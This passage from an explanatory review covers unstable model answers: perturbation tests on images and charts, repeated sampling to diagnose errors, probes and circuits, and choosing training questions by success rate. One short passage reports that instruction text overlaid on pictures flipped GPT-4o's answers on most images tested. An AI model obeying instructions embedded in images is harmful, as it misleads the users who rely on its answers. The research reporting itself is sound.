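The lists also help explain errors that recur in every run. When a model made the final decision from the lists, it missed five of the autism clips every time. For two, the lists contained enough evidence for the formula to flag the clip in every run, so the model's judgment was at fault. For the other three, the lists were nearly empty, which points to a failure of perception. These results are tentative because there were only 43 clips. The researchers also set the formula's cut-offs using the same clips, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

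### Moving a picture by two pixels

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether answers depend on details that should not matter. They altered each picture in 27 ways, such as shifting it sideways by up to 16 pixels, trimming its edges or tilting it by 30 degrees. They also had a language model reword the questions and translate them into 11 languages. They turned random sampling off so that changes in the answers would come from changes in the input.

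In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the picture was shifted two pixels to the left. A person would hardly notice the shift, but it changes which pixels fall inside each patch. Lightly rewording the question also changed the answer to "no".

On NaturalBench, the average alteration changed 4% to 9% of a model's answers, but 23% to 52% of the pictures had at least one alteration that changed the answer. The second range is higher partly because each picture had 27 chances to produce a change. But the instability was also concentrated in certain pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer at least once on 36% of the pictures, compared with the 86% expected if every alteration had an independent 7% chance of changing any answer.

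Some alterations were not harmless because they added text to the picture, such as an instruction to answer "No". These overlays changed GPT-4o's answer at least once on 92% of the pictures tested, compared with 19% for sideways shifts.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then compared stability with accuracy on the original questions. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered 79% of the questions correctly overall. The last column can be calculated from the other numbers.

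| Change | Questions with a stable answer | Accuracy on stable questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 67% | 85% | 66% |
| Altering the picture | 71% | 88% | 56% |
| Translation | 61% | 87% | 66% |
| All three | 43% | 91% | 69% |

Each question has two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time. The model did only slightly better than that on questions where altering the picture could change its answer. When no alteration changed its answer, the model was still wrong 9% of the time. These errors resemble the self-consistent errors that models make in text.

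The stability of several small open models' answers also helped a simple classifier pick out questions that the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash was likely to answer correctly. When Gemini was right on 92% of the picked questions, the picks included 40% of all the questions it answered correctly, compared with 21% when using Gemini's own confidence. The 92% is a modest gain over trusting every answer, since Gemini was right on 82% of all the questions.

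The result suggests that some of the instability comes from the question, for example because an object is hard to see or the wording is unclear. But the models differed considerably in which pictures they gave stable answers about, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.35.

### When agreement can be high and wrong

Altering a photograph can accidentally change the right answer. Tilting it, for instance, may change which of two objects is higher. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, avoided this problem by using charts. A program can redraw a chart from the same data with different colours, fonts or plotting software, and calculate the exact answer. They drew each of 1,050 charts in eight styles and tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model's answers varied across the styles on 59% to 73% of the charts.

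They compared this with sampling eight answers to a single drawing. In both cases they took the most common of the eight answers or, for numbers, the median.

| Model | One answer | Eight samples of one drawing | One answer to each of eight drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 57.6% | 62.4% |

Sampling the same drawing again hardly helped, but redrawing added about 6 percentage points. A likely reason is that the encoder produces the same numbers for the same drawing, so a misreading caused by the drawing's style tends to recur until the style changes. Plotting software had by far the largest effect on the answers. Agreement across drawings also separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement across samples did.

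It can still mislead. Let P(a*) be the probability of the correct answer across redrawings, and β the probability of the most common wrong answer. With enough drawings, the share of answers that match the most common one approaches

agreement = max(P(a*), β)

If the most common answer is wrong, the agreement equals β. Agreement on a wrong answer can therefore be high only if that answer holds most of the probability. For example, agreement will be high if a model nearly always reads a bar of 50 as 60, but not if it reads the bar as 45, 48, 52 or 60 depending on the drawing.

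If no wrong answer accounts for more than 1/L of the model's errors, then β cannot exceed 1/L, and agreement above 1/L guarantees that the most common answer is right. When L is 2, agreement above 50% is enough. When L is 1, the model may make the same error every time, so no level of agreement guarantees that the most common answer is right.

On charts where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50 for the three models, which would put the threshold at 67% to 75%. But half of those charts would need a higher threshold, and nobody can measure L for a new chart without knowing the answer. Eight drawings also tend to exaggerate agreement. If two answers are equally likely, the true agreement is 50%, but the more common answer in a set of eight will make up 64% of the set on average.

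Agreement can even rise while accuracy falls. This happened on unfamiliar chart types in all five runs of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own most common answers.

Khanbayov and Kurban also asked the models for the individual values that each answer depended on. The models misread at least one value on about four-fifths of the charts, and they rarely gave a wrong answer after reading every value correctly. This suggests that perception is the main weakness. However, the models answered more than half of the questions correctly, so on at least a third of the charts they must have answered correctly despite misreading a value. Some questions, such as which bar is tallest, do not need exact values. The researchers also did not check how reliable their questions about individual values were.

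### Misreadings that redrawing cannot reveal

If a misreading does not depend on style, the model will repeat it however the image is redrawn. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) proposed also editing the data so that the correct answer changes by a known amount.

Suppose a bar in a chart shows 50 and a model reads every value 10 too high. It answers 60 whatever the chart's style. If a researcher doubles the data, the answer should double to 120, but the model reads the new bar of 100 as 110. The researcher can detect a problem from this mismatch even without knowing the correct answer.

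Doubling the data would not catch a model that reads every value 20% too high. If the true value were 50, the model would answer 60 and then 120, as expected. Adding 30 to the data would catch the error, because the answer should rise from 60 to 90 but would rise to 96.

In general, let e be the model's error, φ the change that an edit makes to the correct answer, and a the correct answer. The error goes unnoticed when

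e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a))

That is, misreading the edited chart gives the same result as applying the edit to the misread value. Redrawing the chart does not change the correct answer, so this holds for any error, however large, that does not depend on style.

Using both multiplication by c and addition of δ to change the data reveals every error of the form e(a) = αa + β. The multiplication produces a mismatch of β(1 − c), and the addition produces one of δ(α − 1). Both are zero only when α = 1 and β = 0, which means there is no error. But the researchers allowed a 5% tolerance for numbers, so small errors could pass.

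Label mix-ups are harder to detect. If a model always confuses the red series with the blue one, swapping those two labels does not reveal the error. Moving every label along by one place works better. On 150 charts with six categories, it revealed an error on 66, compared with 8 for swapping two labels.

In a test of 900 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 97 wrong answers that were consistent across at least six of eight redrawings of the chart. Editing the charts flagged 54% of these errors, along with 14% of the correct answers. At the same false alarm rate, the model's token probabilities flagged only 26% of the errors. The method requires the data behind the chart. It also has the model read a new chart, so a mismatch may come from a one-off mistake on either chart rather than a consistent misreading.

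### Noticing a difference and answering with the pattern

Models can also repeat a mistake because the surrounding pattern suggests it. Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Pattern over Pixels*, gave five models screenshots of web pages in which one element in a repeated set differed from the rest. The odd element might be a box 80% as wide as the others, or a menu item with text 20% larger. The models also received the page's code, in which the other elements' sizes were set to 100% and the odd element's size was left blank for them to fill in.

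On average, the models repeated the neighbours' value for 70% of the boxes and 80% of the text items, and gave the correct value for only 21% and 8%, respectively. They missed subtle differences more often, repeating the neighbours' value for 82% of boxes that were 10% wider, compared with 51% of those that were 20% narrower.

Some of the explanations mention the difference, but the final answer doesn't reflect it. Gemini 3 Flash described one box as "visibly narrower" than those above it, but answered 100% as "the most consistent choice despite the visual rendering". The correct value was 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated another box at about 118%, which rounds to the correct 120%, but also answered 100%.

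Such cases were a minority. Nguyen and colleagues had another model sort 237 explanations for answers that repeated the neighbours' value. In 59%, the explanation described the odd element as looking the same as the others, which suggests a failure of perception. In 26%, it relied on the code without mentioning how the element looked. In only 15%, it mentioned the difference, but the model still gave the neighbours' value. Most of the explanations came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the proportions may not apply to other models.

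ChatGPT-5.3 repeated the neighbours' value 93% of the time when it answered without reasoning, but about 40% of the time when it reasoned at moderate length. Those longer attempts were right only 21% of the time, so the model often avoided the neighbours' value without finding the correct size. The model determined how much to reason, so these figures do not prove that reasoning caused the drop in repetition.

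The researchers ran each screenshot only once per model, so they did not measure stability directly. But Gemini 3 Flash repeated the neighbours' value for 96% of the text items. If its attempts are independent and 96% is close to its true average, two attempts at the same item would both give that wrong value at least 92% of the time, averaged over the items, so its pattern matching would look very stable.

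## How can unstable questions be used to find out what a model lacks?

When a model makes the same mistake every time, a researcher has only failures to study. An unstable question provides successes and failures by the same model on the same question, so the researcher can compare them and work out what went wrong. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Ask the identical question many times.
2. Ask variants of it, both reworded versions and versions with new numbers or facts.
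3. Check the reasoning behind the correct answers.
4. See whether the wrong answers scatter or repeat.
5. Hide a fact that the answer depends on, and change it between tests, so that the same guess is right in one test and wrong in another.

### One question taken through the five steps

Suppose a researcher asks a model how many nights a hotel guest stays if they arrive on 27 February 2028 and leave on 3 March. The answer is 5, because 2028 is a leap year. In 20 samples, the model answers 5 twelve times, 4 seven times and 6 once, so its estimated success rate is 60%.

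Three rewordings give 11, 12 and 13 correct answers out of 20, so the wording makes little difference. Changing the year to 2027, when the answer is 4, gives 18 correct answers. A model whose success rate was still 60% would get at least 18 right only about once in 280 tests, so most of the errors must come from the leap year.

Eleven of the twelve correct solutions to the original question include 29 February and count the nights properly. The twelfth is a lucky success because it leaves out 29 February but also counts the day of departure as a night, and the two mistakes cancel out.

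Seven of the eight wrong answers are 4, which is the result of giving February 28 days. If arithmetic errors were the main problem, the wrong answers would probably vary more. When the researcher asks directly whether 2028 is a leap year, the model is right 20 times out of 20, so it has the knowledge but often fails to use it.

In the last step, the researcher leaves the year out of the question and lets the model look it up in a booking record. The question is then the same whether the year in the record is 2027 or 2028. In 6 of 20 attempts, the model answers 4 without opening the record. If it opens the record to find the year, it has probably taken leap years into account, so suppose the other 14 answers are all correct. The model then scores 20 out of 20 if the year is 2027 and 14 out of 20 if it is 2028. Six of the correct answers for 2027 were luck, which can't be seen from the perfect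 score alone.

The most likely cause is that the model sometimes uses a sound method and sometimes takes a shortcut, assuming that February has 28 days. If so, a reminder to check for leap years should raise the score on the original question from 12 to about 18 out of 20. The remaining errors should come from counting the day of departure.

Other patterns of results point to other causes:

| Repeats and variants | Wrong answers | Reasoning behind correct answers | Likeliest cause |
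|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never right, whatever the wording | Often scattered | Few or none to check | Missing knowledge |
| Right about as often as chance on every variant | Spread over the plausible answers | Gives no support for the answer | Guess |
| Right on some variants and wrong on others, or mixed where a simple rule fails | Mostly the one that the rule gives | Follows the rule or skips a step | Shortcut |
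| Usually right on every variant, but less often on longer ones | Varied, often close to the right one | Sound | Slip |
| Split between two answers, or always an answer that the key rejects | Repeated, with good reasons | Sound on one reading of the question | Faulty question |

These are only the most likely causes, and several can act at once, as in the hotel example. If a model repeats one wrong answer under every wording, it may have learned a misconception, or the question may be faulty. Someone has to check the answer key to find out which.

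### Known, weak and unknown facts

The number of samples needed for the first step depends on what the researcher wants to know. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia about Arab culture. They asked each question eight times in Arabic and eight in English, at a temperature of 0.7. In each language, they labelled a fact known if at least 75% of the answers were correct (six of eight, if all eight were usable), weak if at least 25% were (two of eight), and unknown otherwise.

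Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. A single sample was usually enough to find them. When that one answer was wrong, the fact was labeled unknown on the full set of eight samples 91% to 97% of the time. Labeling every fact unknown would have been right 71% to 88% of the time, so the single sample added less than the higher figures suggest. Separating known facts from weak ones took at least four samples.

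The weak label was also the least reliable. When Aijaz and colleagues drew eight new answers from one model for 5,004 facts, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known ones stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. Chance can easily change a fact's label near a cut-off. A fact with a true success rate of 70% will be labelled known in 55% of tests and weak in nearly all the others.

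A weak label also does not show why the answers vary. If a question has four plausible answers, a model that guesses blindly will get the label 63% of the time. The label is best treated as a reason to go on to the other steps.

The unknown label is easier to interpret. For 91% to 98% of unknown facts, none of the eight answers was correct, and different models mostly failed on the same facts. This suggests that the training data lacked those facts or covered them too thinly. Extra reasoning did little to make up for this gap, raising the share of Arabic questions labeled known for Gemma-4-12B only from 6.5% to 9.0%. The automatic grading sometimes rejected correct answers, so the true share of unknown facts is probably somewhat lower than reported.

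### Does another wording bring out the answer?

Rephrasing a question can show whether a model has a fact that it failed to give the first time. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked each one again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings.

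If the model answered any version correctly, they called the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from people answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. If the model got every version wrong and never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation.

With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. But many of the illusions were hard to correct. Across the 30 paraphrases, the illusions' median success rate was 0.17 for Gemma (about five wordings) and 0.13 for Llama (about four).

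Kim and colleagues recommend using about ten paraphrases, because the resulting labels agree well with those from all 30. Ten paraphrases will still miss some knowledge, since a model that answers a question correctly on 13% of wordings will fail on all ten about a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on how much knowledge the model cannot access.

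Trying many wordings can also make a model seem to know more than it does. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 30 guesses will be right. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases gave no hints, but a model could still be right by luck. One correct answer in 30 is therefore weak evidence of knowledge when a question has few plausible answers.

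A simpler test was to tell the model that it could say "I don't know". The share of confabulations then fell from 36% to 4%, because the model expressed doubt when answering at least one version of most of those questions. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed.

The two kinds of error also responded differently to attempts to fix them. Methods that relied on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, compared with 4% of the confabulations. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, since a model that sometimes avoids an error may avoid it on any new attempt. Methods that supplied outside information corrected more of the confabulations, but still only about 20%.

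A model can also answer correctly under many wordings by using a shortcut. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows where she was born or because her name sounds Swedish. To tell these apart, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) tested models on invented people in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. A model cannot have memorized facts about someone who does not exist, so if it keeps giving the same country, it must be relying on the name or the phrasing. They also found that 510 of 1,209 correct completions that earlier researchers had treated as factual recall probably relied on such cues.

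### Making a task longer until the model fails

When a task has many steps, researchers can vary its length instead of its wording. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in a row, such as "a, a, a", starting with one item and adding more. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it no longer gave the exact count more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

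The first wrong answer was usually an isolated slip. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model still gave an exact answer at some greater length. When a model reached its real limit, its accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths about a tenth of its capacity.

Near the limit, answers at a particular length could change from one try to the next, but the limit was stable. In five repeat tests, GPT-5.2's capacity was always between 152 and 159, even though its answers were all correct or all incorrect at only 39% of the lengths that all five tests covered. A series of related questions can therefore locate a weakness that no single unstable question could.

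Dai and Fan also worked out how well a guesser could do. Suppose a model has a rough idea of the count and picks one of w nearby numbers at random. Its chance of being exactly right is then q = 1/w. To look as if it can count up to k items, it has to be right at more than half of the k lengths. If its guesses are independent, the probability of this is at most

(4q(1 − q))^(k/2)

Even a model that guesses among only four numbers each time has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing the first 49 lengths, and less than one in a million of passing the first 97. If it guesses among 20 numbers, its chances fall below these levels after 9 and 17 lengths. Guessing therefore cannot explain why a typical model succeeds up to 50 items.

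Some of the wrong answers beyond the limit were round numbers, which suggests guessing. But 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit of its answers was usually right. The model had evidently kept part of the count but dropped 100.

Changing the separator also showed that the models' counting was not fully general. Claude Sonnet 5 could count up to 89 items separated by commas but only up to 19 separated by section signs (§). Across 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, the median change in capacity from reasoning first was zero.

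### What a check of the reasoning can miss

The third step works only if the checker notices the flaws. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 67% of the failed solutions it examined contained no false equation. Many followed a wrong plan or solved a misread question. In one, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, although the problem didn't call for this. A checker who looks only for mistakes within a solution would miss this, so the checker must also compare each step with the question.

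Using a model as the checker creates another problem. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers collected sound solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning but kept the right answers. For example, they deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, or had a model write a circular argument. They then asked nine models and 195 people to grade the results.

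All nine models could solve at least 94% of the original problems, but GPT-5 recognized only 52% of the spoiled solutions as flawed, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognized 83%. On an easier set of problems, people recognized 75%, only slightly below the 81% they could solve. The models often worked out the answer first, found that it matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. These flaws were artificial, but they are similar to the ones a researcher needs to find when a model gets the right answer by luck, so people should check at least some of the correct solutions.

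If a solution jumps to the right answer without explanation, a researcher can also ask the model for the answer alone, to see whether it could have had the answer before it began to reason.

### Changing a fact that the model has not seen

The last step doesn't require judging the reasoning. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026), a model received a table of five candidates, with one relevant entry missing, and had to decide whether exactly one candidate qualified. The instructions stated that a missing entry was unknown, not false, and let the model look it up once.

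Each table came with two possible values for the missing entry. Under one value, only one candidate qualified, so naming that candidate was correct, but the same answer was wrong under the other value. The model could not tell which value applied without looking it up, so if it named a candidate without checking, its answer was unsupported even when it was right.

Bronder gave Qwen3-32B 64 such problems. The model gave unsupported answers to 21 of them, and 11 of those were right by accident. It answered 54 problems correctly (84%), but only 43 of those answers were supported (67% of all problems). When a program detected the unsupported answers and supplied the missing entries, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones.

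The program tried every possible value of the missing entry, so it did not need the correct answers. If the correct answer depended on the value, the program treated any named candidate as unsupported until the model had looked up the entry.

In a larger experiment with new problems, the model gave unsupported answers in 33 of 512 attempts. Bronder then replayed each one from the point where the model had answered. Supplying an entry that ruled out the answer made the model withdraw it all 33 times, while a reply of the same length with no useful information never did. The model had lacked the evidence, and another turn alone was not enough.

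The model failed to look up the entry only sporadically. Its 33 unsupported answers came from 31 problems, each attempted twice, and on 29 of them it failed only once. A single attempt at a problem could easily have missed the weakness. The failure rate ranged from 6% to 33% across the experiments, and a Gemma 4 model looked up the entry in all 512 attempts. The tables were small and artificial, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail this way in ordinary use.

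### Does looking inside the model help?

One way to look inside a model is to train a classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. Aijaz and colleagues did this for three models, using activity from before the models had written anything. The probes separated known facts from unknown ones with AUROC scores of 0.89 to 0.95 out of 1. But the researchers left out weak facts, the ones that produce unstable questions.

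Probes can also predict success once a model has begun to reason. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe that used only the first step of the reasoning scored 0.79, but 0.69 on a DeepSeek model. Such a probe may partly be detecting how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, and reports that internal activity early in the reasoning still distinguishes them.

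These probes predict whether an answer is correct, rather than whether the model reached it by luck or sound reasoning. Sun and colleagues came closer by training probes to recognize valid reasoning. Those probes worked to some extent but often failed on flawed solutions with the right answer. The models were also grading these solutions, rather than generating them through repeated sampling.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. In six open models, Dai and Fan could still read a rough signal of the count from the early layers after the models had passed their limits and were answering wrongly. To find out what produces an answer, researchers look for circuits, sets of a model's components and connections that are meant to account for how the model does a task. They test a circuit by replacing the activity of everything else in the model, for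 example with average values, and checking whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out what makes the model fail. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested several circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary". The circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, a circuit that disagreed with one of the model's wrong answers gave the right one.

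The researchers then added back some of the attention heads that one circuit had left out. The share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Replacing the information about the object in the sentence, such as a bone, with information about a snack corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object has no bearing on who received it, so an irrelevant detail had helped cause these errors.

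Some of the gap between right and wrong answers may arise because errors tend to be close calls, which small changes can reverse. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, the gap narrowed in several other tasks but remained for GPT-2 small. The study also treated the name with the higher score as the model's answer instead of sampling at random, so the model gets the same sentences wrong every time.

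Correct answers to the same kind of task may not come from the same circuit either. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found separate circuits for different versions of four tasks in up to three models, then tested whether each circuit also worked on another version of its task. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on the other's version. In 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. For example, one model had to recall which object was in a box. A circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

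A model that succeeds on one variant of a question and fails on another may be using different mechanisms for the two. A single circuit can hide such differences. When Rai and colleagues mixed examples from two unrelated tasks, they obtained one circuit that worked about as well on each task as the separate circuit they had found for it. Similarly, a circuit based on all the correct answers to an unstable question could combine the mechanism behind the sound answers with whatever produced the lucky ones.

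No study appears to have found a mechanism that distinguishes correct answers reached by luck from those reached by sound reasoning on the same question. To look for one, researchers would need many correct answers to one unstable question, and people would need to judge the reasoning behind each. Researchers could then look for internal activity that differs between the sound and lucky attempts, and transfer it from one attempt to another to see whether the reasoning changes.

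## How are unstable questions used in training, and what do models learn from them?

Comparing a model's right and wrong answers to an unstable question can help train the model as well as diagnose it. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards makes this comparison automatically.

### How a model learns from a group of answers

A widely used version of this training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It works as follows:

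1. The model samples a group of G answers to one question, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result become less likely.

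The number from step 4 is the answer's advantage. If r_i is the reward of answer i, then

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones has −0.38. Training pushes the model strongly towards the correct answer and slightly away from each wrong one. With seven correct answers, each has an advantage of +0.38 and the single wrong one has −2.65. With four correct and four wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1.

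The program checks only the final result, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes good steps in failed attempts less likely and bad steps in successful ones more likely. Over many groups, steps that tend to lead to correct answers should still become more likely.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average. All the advantages are then zero and the group teaches nothing. For a question with success rate p, the chance of such a useless group is

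p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | Useless groups, G = 8 | Useless groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

If a model always or never solves a question, the groups of answers sampled for that question provide no training signal about correctness. Some systems also reward features such as the right format, so these groups may still provide a small signal about those features.

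### Is a success rate of one half the best?

The variance of a right-or-wrong reward, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show how this spread affects what GRPO does with a question. The size of the push that the question gives the model's parameters is

√(p(1 − p)) × D

where D measures how different the changes favoring correct answers are from the changes favoring wrong ones. The first factor is largest at p = 0.5, but it falls slowly at first. At a success rate of 20% it is still 80% of its maximum, and at 10% it is 60%. D also varies from question to question, so two questions with the same success rate can teach different amounts. Mahrooghi and colleagues therefore offer the formula as a simplified intuition and not as a full theory of training.

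Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion by another route. They ask how far the original model is from the ideal result of training, and give the minimum distance as

p(1 − p) / (2β²)

where β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior. This formula is really an approximation that works when β is large. With β = 1 and p = 0.5, it gives 0.125, but the exact distance is 0.120, which is below the supposed minimum. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the exact distance is largest at a success rate of about 10%. It is always zero when p is 0 or 1, so the argument does show that such questions have nothing to teach, but it does not single out 50% as the best rate in general.

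### Choosing questions as the model improves

Bae and colleagues tested the idea on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. The software discarded questions whose success rate fell outside a chosen range and kept drawing new ones until it had 16 questions to train on. The table shows the average score on five mathematics tests afterwards:

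| Questions kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All questions | 26.3% |
| All except those never solved | 24.9% |
| All except those always solved | 24.2% |
| Solved at least once but not always | 27.3% |
| Success rate between 10% and 90% | 28.4% |
| Between 20% and 80% | 29.8% |
| Between 30% and 70% | 30.1% |
| Between 40% and 60% | 29.9% |

Dropping both the easiest and the hardest questions helped, and narrowing the range helped further until the gains levelled off. In a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping only questions it answered correctly 30% to 70% of the time raised the average score on five tests from 39.6% to 41.8%. But dropping only the easiest or only the hardest questions made the results worse than using every question, which the variance argument does not predict. Bae and colleagues think that training needs a balance between rewarding successes and penalizing failures. Chance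 may also have affected the results, since one question on AIME, the smallest of the five tests, moves the average by 0.7 points.

Training with the narrowest range overtook ordinary GRPO's best result in less than half as many steps. But it also made the model answer many questions that the software then threw away, which can slow the whole run.

Mahrooghi and colleagues avoid much of this waste by choosing questions before the model answers them. They train a second, much smaller model to predict the spread of rewards, √(p(1 − p)), from the question alone. The small model scores a random set of candidate questions, and the main model usually trains on the one with the highest predicted spread. The main model's answers then become new training data for the small model, so the predictions can adjust as the main model improves.

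They tested five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on a collection of more than 3 million mathematics problems. After the same number of steps, models trained with selection were 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than those trained with ordinary GRPO. Selection matched ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps, and in up to 78% fewer across all the experiments. Both kinds of run ended at the same step, so the comparison does not show whether ordinary training would have caught up with more steps.

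In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with several existing methods for finding questions it would solve half the time. Most of these methods sped up training, but final accuracy on the MATH-500 test was only slightly higher than with randomly selected questions (67.9% to 69.8%, compared with 67.4%).

Estimates of difficulty became outdated as the model learned. The existing methods were off by more than 0.25 (two answers in eight) on average. Even two fresh sets of eight answers from the same model differed by about 0.17.

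To update the estimates cheaply, Zhou and colleagues keep old answers and give more weight to those that the current model would be likely to write. If w_k is the weight of stored answer k, the estimated failure rate is

Σ_k w_k(1 − r_k) / Σ_k w_k

Suppose the software has stored two right answers and two wrong ones. The current model is three times as likely as the old one to write each right answer, and as likely as the old one to write each wrong answer. The weights are 3, 3, 1 and 1, so the estimated failure rate is 2/8, or 25%, instead of the unweighted 50%.

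The full method also rewards shorter correct answers to easy questions and gives the model more attempts at hard ones, some with an earlier successful solution as a hint. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 72.6%, and on its hardest problems from 45.5% to 53.6%. Using the new estimates to choose questions, without these other changes, had reached 69.8%, so much of the improvement came from how the model was trained on the questions rather than which ones it saw.

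### How much does the exact range matter?

If the push from a question falls slowly on either side of 50%, the exact range should make little difference. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, compared three ranges for open-ended questions that have no single correct answer. A judge model marked each answer against a list of criteria, known as a rubric, and the researchers kept questions according to how often the original model met the criteria. The table shows scores for difficult requests and creative writing on the ArenaHard test, and for legal reasoning on PLawBench:

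| Pass rates kept | Training questions | Difficult requests | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

No range was best on everything. The lowest range had less than half as many questions as the others, which may explain its weaker results. In a separate comparison, training without any filter lowered scores on difficult requests by 6.8 points. Excluding the extremes therefore seems to matter more than exactly where the limits are set.

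Success rates also miss some of what makes a question useful. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, selected questions without sampling any answers. They switched off each of the 784 attention heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found 46 whose loss hurt the model more on olympiad-style problems than on simple arithmetic. They then ran each of 17,186 training problems through the model once and ranked the problems by how active those heads became, after adjusting for length.

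Surprisingly, training on the tenth of problems that activated the reasoning heads least gave the best results on three of the five main tests, beating a random tenth by 2.0 points on GSM8K, 1.6 on OlympiadBench and 2.9 on Minerva. It did slightly worse than the random tenth on MATH-500 and AIME. The activation ranking explained less than 2% of the variation in success rates, so selecting problems this way was not simply selecting easy or hard ones.

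This is weak support for using the 46 heads as a general guide. Accuracy varied a good deal across the five training runs, and training on problems selected with 46 randomly chosen heads gave almost the same GSM8K score (85.7% against 85.8%). In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on the problems that activated the heads most gave better results. When Chen and colleagues started from a narrower collection of olympiad problems, selection made no clear difference.

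By the end of training, the model earned an average reward of only 0.265 on the least-activating problems, compared with 0.470 on random problems, yet training on the least-activating problems led to higher scores on the three tests. The model earned 0.775 on problems selected by an earlier method, but training on them led to a lower AIME score than training on random problems. Across all the runs, training reward hardly predicted test accuracy. A model may learn more from practising on problems that it still mostly gets wrong.

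### What about questions the model never solves?

Vision models show a similar pattern. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained models to find an object that meets a need. For example, when asked for something to hold soapy water, the model must draw a box around a bucket. Its reward is the overlap between its box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. An answer counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.5.

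Because the reward is a fraction, a model's answers can all be wrong and still earn different rewards. Overlaps of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 all count as failures, but GRPO would push the model towards the answer that scored 0.4. Sun and colleagues discarded questions where every answer failed, because they did not want to train the model on differences between failures. From the rest, they selected three easy and six medium questions for every hard one, favoring those with a larger spread of rewards. This worked better than random selection, while training only on questions that the original model had failed worked worse. The final set was 5% of the size of the set used for the model's earlier training.

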